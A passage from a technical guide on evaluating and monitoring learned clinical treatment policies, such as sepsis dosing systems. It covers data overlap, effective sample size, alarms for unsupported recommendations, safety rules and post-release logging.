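In the running example, suppose the critic scores no treatment highest for severe patients because of the three lucky survivors, and the imitation model proposes no treatment 1% of the time. The policy leaves a severe patient untreated with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is 7.7% for N = 8 and 63% for N = 100. Pei and colleagues also sharpen the proposal probabilities by raising them to the power 1/0.7 and rescaling. This would reduce the 1% to 0.14%, so the policy with N = 8 would leave about 1.1% of severe patients untreated, roughly as many as the doctors did.

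N therefore controls how far the policy can move from the imitation model. The policy cannot make any action more than N times as likely as the imitation model does, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from that model is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 0.64 for N = 4 and 1.20 for N = 8. These limits are relative to the imitation model and do not directly bound how far the policy departs from the logged decisions. If the imitation model overstates how often clinicians choose a dose, selection can amplify the error, and the researchers note that their bound does not guarantee coverage.

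They estimated each policy's value on 500 test patients, with survival worth 1, death worth −1, and a discount of 1% per step.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate (95% interval) | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 0.567 |
| Imitation only (N = 1) | −0.108 (−0.367 to 1.411) | 0.583 |
| Best of 4 | 0.977 (0.798 to 1.046) | 0.687 |
| Best of 8 | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 0.685 |
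| Critic chooses from all 25 actions | 0.931 (0.847 to 1.057) | 0.684 |

For N = 8, the doubly robust estimate of the gain over clinicians was 0.214, with an interval from 0.091 to 0.300. This is hard to believe because, for stays of average length, a value of 0.881 would mean that only about 2% of patients died, compared with 15.2% in the test set. The estimate for imitation alone, a policy trained to copy the clinicians, would mean that more than half died.

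The weights explain these results. The effective sample size for N = 8 was 1.9 patients out of 500, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. Even a simple numerical model trained to imitate clinicians had an effective sample size of only 2.5, because small differences from the estimated behaviour policy multiply over a stay. The narrow interval is weak evidence that the estimate is reliable, since resampling the same patients cannot make up for having so few informative ones.

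Fitted Q-evaluation gives a more plausible gain of 0.118, but it depends on extrapolation. It also appears to undervalue the clinicians' decisions, since their patients' actual survival is worth about 0.64 for stays of average length. By fitted Q-evaluation, four proposals did as well as eight, so departing further from practice brought no visible benefit.

Letting the critic choose freely did not help either, and it reduced overlap. The researchers limited each step's importance ratio to between 1/20 and 20. These limits affected 92% of steps when the critic chose freely, compared with 47% for the best of eight. In many of the affected steps, clinicians probably gave a dose that the policy would almost never choose.

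The language model itself did not raise the estimated value. When Pei and colleagues replaced it with a small numerical network, fitted Q-evaluation estimated the network's value at 0.583 before selection and 0.711 after. They say the language model's contribution is an interface that clinicians can read.

At a second hospital, in Beijing, they reused the language model for 571 patients, retrained the critic, and limited the decision to the vasopressor level. They also mixed each policy with a model of the local clinicians until every step's ratio was between 1/20 and 20. The gain was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so the comparison with better overlap does not show a clear benefit. A smaller gain was to be expected, because mixing brings any policy closer to the clinicians.

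*ClinSDT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model only to turn descriptions of the patient's condition into numbers, and another model chooses the dose. To improve on the clinicians, the researchers consider doses near the documented one, along with the policy's own suggestion. A forecasting model predicts the patient's response to each, and they discard doses whose predictions are too uncertain.

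"Near" means within two levels for each drug on a five-level scale, which allows between 9 and all 25 combinations. The researchers also use the forecasting model to simulate the patients on whom they test the finished policy. If the model overestimates how well patients do on an unusual dose, this error can lead the policy to choose that dose and then make the choice look successful.

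## Detecting unsupported recommendations before and after release

Developers can compare all of a policy's recommendations with the log before release, then check each recommendation as it appears after release. They also have to monitor the new records, because doctors who follow the policy's recommendations change the data that later checks depend on.

### Comparing a policy with the log

A good starting point is to run the policy on every logged case, estimate the propensity of each recommended action, and calculate the share below a cutoff such as 5%. In the running example, a policy that treats mild patients and leaves severe ones untreated makes recommendations below this cutoff for 40% of patients.

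Inspecting the importance weights is not enough to detect unsupported recommendations. Matsson and Johansson (2021), in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, point out that actions with a propensity near zero almost never appear in a log. The analyst therefore usually has no weight to inspect for such an action, however often the policy recommends it.

A table of recommended against logged actions shows where the policy departs from practice:

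| Patients | Recommendation | Number | Doctors did the same | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Treat | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| Severe | Do not treat | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| All | | 1,000 | 304 | 30% |

The 1% agreement for severe patients should cause concern, though the overall agreement of 30% might not, since the policy is meant to differ from the doctors. Rhee similarly broke down disagreements in the stroke registry and found that 57% involved the decision to add a statin.

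Such a table can also guide a review of individual patients. Ji and colleagues began their audit with the 15 of 750 states in which clinicians had taken the recommended action at most 1% of the time. They also looked for patients whose predicted results were surprisingly good. One such patient, who had advanced lung cancer, died of respiratory failure, but all five simulations from the same starting state ended in survival. The model's inputs did not describe the tumour. A propensity check would miss such an error if the recommended treatments were common.

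### How large should the effective sample size be?

Researchers set very different minimums for effective sample size. Rhee requires 10% of the log. Pei and colleagues used the same share at their second hospital, where it had to hold at every time step and no patient could account for more than 10% of the total weight. Owen's rule requires only 1%. The sepsis studies by Liu and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues instead required an effective sample size of 200 patients.

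The policy in the table has an effective sample size of about 24, or 2.4% of the log. It passes the 1% rule but fails the 10% rule and the rule of 200. In a log ten times as large with the same proportions, the effective sample size would be about 243. The estimate would be more precise and the policy would pass the rule of 200, but the percentage would still be 2.4%. A 10% rule also requires an effective sample size of 50 for a test set of 500 patients, like Pei and colleagues', and nearly 4,500 for Rhee's 44,894.

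It makes more sense to start from the precision that the decision requires. For a survival rate p, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n_eff ).

When survival is near 50%, a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires an effective sample size of about 96 patients, and a margin of 5 points requires about 384. Each group should meet this requirement separately, and the four untreated severe patients are far too few to do so.

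Setting some minimum effective sample size clearly matters. When Liu and colleagues removed theirs, the four comparison methods chose policies with effective sample sizes between 1.3 and 21 on the test patients. The policy at 1.3 had the highest estimated value, 96.3, with an interval from 57 to 100. Their own method, which allows only actions logged for similar patients, still chose a policy with an effective sample size of 528.

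But a minimum can be too strict. In simulations, *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* found that raising the minimum first removed bad policies and then began to reject good ones. The minimum was seldom necessary for policies close to the one that produced the log. Tang and colleagues repeated their comparison at a range of minimums, and their method generally kept its advantage. Reporting results across a range of minimums is more informative than reporting a single pass or fail.

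A high effective sample size can also be meaningless. Pei and colleagues report 500 out of 500 for the clinicians' policy, but they compared the estimated behaviour policy with itself, which makes every weight equal to one whether or not the estimate is accurate.

Many studies omit the check. Rhee reviewed three widely cited papers on reinforcement learning in medicine, including the AI Clinician paper, and found that none reported whether it met the 10% minimum.

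### Tests and summary measures of overlap

Ma, Sasaki and Wang (2024), in *Testing Limited Overlap*, offer a formal test. Reweighting divides outcomes by the propensity e(X), and the usual confidence intervals are valid in large samples only if the squares of the resulting values have a finite average. For ordinary outcomes, this requires

E[1/e(X)] < ∞.

The null hypothesis is that this average is infinite, so rejecting it is reassuring. Failing to reject it does not prove that overlap is poor, because the test may lack power.

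The test uses only the k smallest estimated propensities, for example the smallest 50. If e₍₁₎ is the smallest and e₍ₖ₎ the kth smallest, it examines the ratios

(1/e₍ᵢ₎ − 1/e₍ₖ₎) / (1/e₍₁₎ − 1/e₍ₖ₎).

These show how the extreme values are spaced, regardless of their scale. If a few reciprocals lie far beyond the rest, the average is more likely to be infinite. A larger k gives the test more power but makes it rely on less extreme cases.

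Propensities can fail this requirement even when their histogram looks harmless. If the propensities e are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the histogram is flat, but the average of 1/e is infinite.

A log can pass the test and still have too little data. In the running example, the reciprocal of the propensity of no treatment averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 100 = 41.2, which is finite, so the usual intervals would work in a very large log. But this log has only four untreated severe patients. The test also needs accurate estimates of the smallest propensities, which are the hardest to estimate.

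*Sample size and power calculations for causal inference of observational studies* (2025) proposes a rule of thumb for judging overlap from a coefficient that compares the treated and untreated groups. The coefficient is 1 when the groups have the same mix of propensities and 0 when they have none in common. Values below 0.8 indicate very poor overlap, 0.8 to 0.9 poor, 0.9 to 0.95 moderate and above 0.95 good. Evenly spread propensities give about 0.79, so the 0.8 cutoff for very poor overlap is close to the point where the formal test's requirement fails.

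For groups of cases, the coefficient is the sum, over the groups, of the square root of each group's share among treated patients times its share among untreated ones:

√(0.431 × 0.987) + √(0.569 × 0.013) ≈ 0.74.

The running example therefore has very poor overlap by this measure. But the coefficient depends only on the log, so it is 0.74 both for a policy that treats everyone, which the log supports well, and for one that leaves severe patients untreated.

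### Rules that describe where overlap holds

A hospital also needs to know which patients a policy is suitable for. In the running example, those are the patients with mild illness. When the data has hundreds of features, an analyst needs a method to find such a description.

Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, developed one called OverRule. It works in three steps:

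1. It learns rules that cover nearly all the logged cases while including as little as possible of the space of conceivable cases. To do this, it compares the real cases with artificial ones generated at random.
2. It estimates propensities and marks each logged case in which every action the policy may take has a propensity of at least 0.1.
3. It learns short rules that reproduce those marks.

A new case is inside the overlap region only if it satisfies both sets of rules. The rules from the first step are necessary because a propensity model returns a number for any case, even one unlike anything in the log. Oberst and colleagues illustrate this with measurements of iris flowers. They described the overlap between two species, then added flowers of a third species that was not in the original data. An older method, which finds the largest box of cases with acceptable propensities, placed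 several of the new flowers inside the overlap region. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), which introduced the box method, warns that people with non-zero estimated propensities can fall outside the area of overlap.

Readable rules lose some accuracy. On a job-training dataset where the researchers knew who belonged in the overlap region, a propensity model had a balanced accuracy of 96%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a method's accuracy for people inside the region and its accuracy for people outside it. OverRule's approximation of that model reached 88%, and the box reached 80%.

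Oberst and colleagues also applied the method to a treatment guideline for urinary tract infections, using records of about 65,000 patients. The guideline recommends one of two antibiotics, provided the patient has not recently taken it or had an infection resistant to it. If neither qualifies, it recommends a third. Under the method's rules, 64% of patients had enough overlap to evaluate this policy. The rules covered 96% of a separately defined group to whom the guideline clearly applies. An infectious disease specialist said the rules mainly described outpatients and uncomplicated hospital cases, where doctors do use the guideline.

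The description of the overlap region depends on the settings. For high and low opioid doses after surgery, one set of rules covered 27% of patients and another covered 36%. Two surgeons and a medical student found the rules easy to understand, but they struggled with a version that described the patients outside the region, because it contained double negatives.

Decision trees are a simpler alternative. *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing* (2021) uses them because gaps in overlap often come from regulations or business rules, which a tree can express as a few conditions. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses* (2026) applies the PoRT algorithm, which searches for subgroups with extreme propensities, first using single features and then combinations. The paper's example stopped at two features and found no violations,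 but it would have missed a gap that appears only when three features are combined.

### Four signals for a single recommendation

After release, the hospital can run similar checks on each new recommendation. Useful signals are the estimated propensity of the recommended action, the number of similar logged cases with that action, disagreement among value models, and the distance from the new case to the nearest logged ones.

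Recommending an unusual action for a familiar kind of patient requires a different response from recommending any action for an unfamiliar kind of patient. Suppose the log in the running example contains only adults. The table compares three recommendations.

| Recommendation | Propensity | Similar cases with that action | Value models | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat a mild adult | 0.50 | 300 | Agree | Small |
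| Leave a severe adult untreated | 0.01 | 4 | May agree | Small |
| Treat a severe child | 0.99, by extrapolation | 0 | May agree | Large |

The estimated propensity reveals the problem with the severely ill adult but not the problem with the child. The propensity model has learned that doctors treat severely ill patients, and it applies this pattern to the child even though the logs contain no children. If the model leaves out severity, it can also miss the problem with the adult.

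Distance identifies the child but misses the severe adult, who resembles 400 patients in the log. Distance also depends on which features the analyst includes and how much each one counts. If age is one of 200 features, a child may not appear especially far from the adults.

The number of similar cases can reveal both problems, but only with a suitable definition of "similar". If cases only have to match on severity, the child has 396 similar treated cases. If they have to match on hundreds of features, almost every patient has none. D'Amour and colleagues describe the same difficulty for overlap in general. The analyst should also report the number of similar cases regardless of the action taken. This count distinguishes the two situations, because the severe adult has 400 such cases and the child has none.

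Disagreement among value models is the least dependable of the four checks. Models that differ only in their random starting points learn from the same four untreated patients, three of whom survived, and may all predict 75% survival without treatment. Training each model on a different random sample of the log helps, because with so few patients the estimates would typically vary by about 22 percentage points. But models that share a wrong assumption, such as a constant treatment effect, can still agree on a wrong answer.

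Pei and colleagues' sepsis system uses a filter that favors doses on which two value estimates agree. The filter barely changed the estimated value under fitted Q-evaluation, from 0.678 to 0.685. When a numerical network proposed the doses, the filter lowered the estimate from 0.769 to 0.711. The researchers describe the filter as a cautious option and do not claim that it identifies reliable values. If no dose passes, the system ignores the filter and still makes a recommendation.

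Distance is worth checking first because the other three signals are extrapolations if the patient resembles nobody in the log. If the log contains similar patients, the propensity and the count show whether those patients received the recommended action, and disagreement can provide an additional warning.

### How many alarms are right

A combination of these signals can trigger an alarm, but it will make mistakes. Let b be the share of recommendations that are unsupported, d the share of those that trigger an alarm, and f the share of supported recommendations that trigger one wrongly. The share of alarms that are right is

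b × d / [ b × d + (1 − b) × f ].

Suppose 2% of recommendations are unsupported, and the system detects 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of every 1,000 recommendations, 20 are unsupported, and 18 of those trigger an alarm. The 980 supported recommendations trigger another 49 alarms. So 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are correct.

| Unsupported | Detected | False-alarm rate | Alarms per 1,000 | Share right |
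|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 5% | 54 | 8% |
| 2% | 60% | 5% | 61 | 20% |
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 67 | 27% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 28 | 65% |
| 26% | 90% | 5% | 271 | 86% |

The last row uses a base rate like that of the AI Clinician, whose 100 least supported states made up 26% of the training data. Most alarms for such a policy would be right, but there would be so many that the hospital should correct the policy instead of relying on alarms. If developers have already applied a support constraint, unsupported recommendations should be rare, and most alarms may be false. Doctors who find that three in four alarms are unfounded may start to ignore them all. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% helps much more than detecting the last few unsupported cases.

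Developers can estimate the detection rate by creating gaps on purpose. Oberst and colleagues removed all men with an irregular heartbeat, about 5% of patients, from a sample of hospital records. OverRule's description then included the missing group in 50% to 88% of runs, depending on the settings. A detection rate of 90% may therefore be optimistic for gaps that involve two features.

An alarm indicates a lack of evidence about a recommendation, and some of the recommendations it flags would help patients. Confounding can also make a recommendation wrong even when it is well supported.

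### Responding to a flagged recommendation

The least intrusive response is to show doctors the evidence. "Doctors left 4 of 400 similar patients untreated, and 3 of the 4 survived" is more useful than "estimated survival 75%". The display could also include the 95% interval for that survival rate, which runs from about 19% to 99%.

The system can also show similar cases from the log. Matsson and Johansson trained a model of doctors' decisions that selects ten real patient histories from the log and compares each patient with them. Each prediction uses only the two most similar histories, and the model was about as accurate as ordinary models. A doctor can read those two histories and judge whether the comparison is reasonable. But ten histories cannot represent every rare kind of patient, so the system should also show how similar the closest one is to the patient.

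The system can also fall back on usual practice. This works when the log contains similar patients but doctors rarely chose the recommended action, because the log still shows what doctors normally do and how well it works. For the severely ill adult, the system would recommend treatment. The log shows no usual practice for the severely ill child, so the system should hand the case to a doctor without a recommendation.

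Rhee's stroke system uses four fixed rules to block drugs that conflict with medical guidance, such as anticoagulants for patients with severe kidney failure. If the rules block every option, the system recommends a conservative action. The learned policy broke a rule in 6% of cases, and the system corrected all of these before making a recommendation. Two other rules, on drug allergies and on statins for patients with liver disease, could not run because the registry lacked the necessary data. A hospital should check that it has the data each rule needs before relying on that rule.

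If the log supports several actions and their estimated values are close, the assistant can offer all of them. For a patient with a mild case in the running example, it would list both treatment and no treatment. Listing both reflects the evidence more accurately than recommending one based on a small difference between estimates. It also leaves doctors free to make different choices, which helps preserve overlap in future records.

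Handing a case to a person works only if someone has time to consider it. In the main example above, a system that handed over every flagged case would create 67 reviews per 1,000 recommendations, 49 of them unnecessary. The diuretic policy described earlier avoided such alarms by having deferral built in.

### Safety rules for the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician's developers later worked with safety engineers to look for dangerous recommendations. *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a University of York post by two of the researchers, explains that the engineers had identified a hazard in the system's lack of fixed limits to prevent obviously dangerous decisions.

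In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four dangerous scenarios and counted how often clinicians' decisions matched them in a dataset of 984,269 decision points.

| Scenario | Times the condition arose | Clinicians took the dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure, no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
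| High blood pressure, maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of low fluid volume, no fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload, maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

In two scenarios, clinicians usually took the action that the researchers considered dangerous, so a propensity check would have found it well supported. Clinicians may have had good reasons. For example, they may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Still, the table shows that an action's support in a log does not establish that it is safe.

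The original AI Clinician recommended a dangerous action at 20,079 decision points, compared with 21,489 for clinicians. The researchers then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each dangerous decision, which reduced the number to 18,929, or 12% below the clinicians' figure. The remaining dangerous recommendations show that a penalty discourages such actions but does not rule them out.

The penalty is less reliable for unsupported actions because the researchers applied it to dangerous decisions that clinicians had made in the training data. If clinicians never took a dangerous action in some kind of case, the penalty never applied there, and the model could still overrate the action. A rule that blocks dangerous recommendations at the moment of use doesn't depend on whether clinicians ever took the action.

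Festor and colleagues estimated the retrained policy's value at 90, the original policy's at 99.5 and the clinicians' at 0. If survival still earned 100 points and death −100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died, and a value of 0 would mean that about half did. Such estimates are a poor basis for concluding that the added safety barely reduced the policy's value.

The four scenarios also cover only extremes. In the state that Ji and colleagues examined, the recommendation was 212 ml of fluid an hour and a vasopressor dose of 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The limits in the scenarios are 240 ml and 0.65 micrograms. The recommendation would have passed all four rules even though clinicians hardly ever chose it, so a hospital needs both kinds of check.

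### Whether users notice bad advice

Reviewers with enough time and a complete record can find bad recommendations, as Ji and colleagues did by reading patients' notes. But they chose suspicious cases in advance and knew how each stay had ended, and a doctor at the bedside has neither advantage.

Angelova and colleagues found that most bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, which suggests that people are often poor at choosing when to override a system. This finding covers overrides of all kinds, so people may do better with recommendations that are clearly unusual.

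The University of York's post describes plans to test the AI Clinician in a realistic simulated intensive care unit, to study how clinicians interact with it and what affects their trust in it. Such a test should mix good and deliberately bad recommendations and measure how often doctors reject each kind, because doctors who reject everything would catch every bad recommendation but gain nothing from the good ones.

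Written explanations may not help users notice that a recommendation lacks support. In Pei and colleagues' system, the language model that explains each dose receives the patient's measurements and the dose itself, but not the estimated values or how far the value models disagree. It can therefore write a fluent justification for a dose that hardly any clinician gave. The researchers illustrate how a doctor might compare the explanation with the measurements and lower the dose, but they did not test this with clinicians. If the explanation included the number of similar cases, the doctor could question a dose that had few of them.

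### How logs narrow after release

An assistant can reduce overlap even if its advice is good. Suppose it recommends treatment for every mild patient. Doctors follow it 95% of the time, and in the other 5% of cases they decide as before, treating half of the patients. The probability that a mild patient goes untreated then falls from 50% to 2.5%. Of the next 600 mild patients, about 15 go untreated instead of 300.

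Those 15 patients are also a less reliable comparison group. Their doctors went against the recommendation to treat, perhaps because of something missing from the record. If doctors withheld treatment from patients who looked unusually strong, survival without treatment will appear too high. The new log therefore has less overlap than the old one and possibly more confounding.

Pooling old and new records can hide the change. Nearly all of the 315 untreated mild patients come from the period before release, yet they make up 26% of the 1,200 mild patients in the pooled records, which seems ample. If a new drug or a change in the illness has altered survival since then, the older records may no longer apply. The hospital should calculate propensities and effective sample sizes by period as well as by kind of patient.

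### Why the system should record probabilities

Once an assistant makes recommendations, its operator can know exactly how likely each one was. For each case, the operator should store the available options, the probability of recommending each one, the system version, the recommendation and what the person then did. People's reasons for overriding a recommendation are also worth recording, since they may reveal a missing confounder.

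Estimating these probabilities afterwards is risky. If the true propensity is 1% and the estimate is 0.5%, the importance weight doubles from 100 to 200. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2008) shows that such an error can be hard to notice. In one simulated sample, an incorrect propensity model produced scores that correlated at about 0.9 with the correct model's, and a standard check gave little reason to change the model. But over 1,000 samples, reweighted estimates from the incorrect model were biased and far less precise.

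The recorded probabilities apply to recommendations, which are different from treatments. Suppose the assistant recommends no treatment to 10% of mild patients at random and treatment to the rest. Doctors follow it 80% of the time and otherwise treat half of the patients. The chance of going untreated is then

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

The operator knows the 10% exactly but would have to estimate the 18%. It can use the 10% to evaluate different ways of making recommendations, with doctors' overrides included in the results. Hospitals often want this evaluation because they control the assistant and not the doctors. Learning the effect of the treatment itself requires further assumptions.

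*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends monitoring the effective sample size in a system that learns from its own logs, and suggests two ways to increase it. The operator can keep the probabilities of logged actions from becoming too small, and can favor new policies that give those actions a high probability. Only the first collects new evidence, because the second keeps the new policy closer to what the log already contains.

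### Randomising between options judged equivalent

To keep probabilities away from zero, the assistant must sometimes recommend an option it doesn't rank first. This is easiest to justify when doctors consider the options equally good. In the running example, 90% of mild patients survive with or without treatment. The table shows what the hospital would learn from the next 600 mild patients if doctors followed the recommendations. The last column shows the harm if leaving patients untreated turned out to lower survival by 2 percentage points.

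| Share given no treatment | Patients | Standard error of the difference | Extra deaths if 2 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 15 | 7.8 points | 0.3 |
| 10% | 60 | 4.1 points | 1.2 |
| 50% | 300 | 2.4 points | 6 |

An even split gives the most information, but it does the most harm if the doctors' judgement is wrong. A 10% share is a reasonable compromise for a system that will run for a long time. With ten times as many patients, the standard error would be about 1.3 points. The operator can reduce the share as evidence accumulates, as long as it records each change.

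If doctors pick from a list of acceptable options, they may give one option to patients who look stronger, which would confound the comparison. Recommending one of the options at random restores overlap without adding confounding, because the recommendation doesn't depend on how the patient looks. The comparison remains fair only if analysts group patients by the recommendation they received, even if their doctors overrode it.

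Recommending no treatment for 10% of severe patients would affect 40 patients per 1,000 admissions and cause about 12 extra deaths if doctors complied. The hospital would not know the number of deaths in advance, but doctors' near-unanimous agreement on treating these patients should be enough to rule out routine randomisation. Before anyone withheld treatment, researchers would need to design a separate trial with ethical review, informed consent and rules for stopping early. Randomising treatment for mild patients would provide no direct evidence about severe ones.
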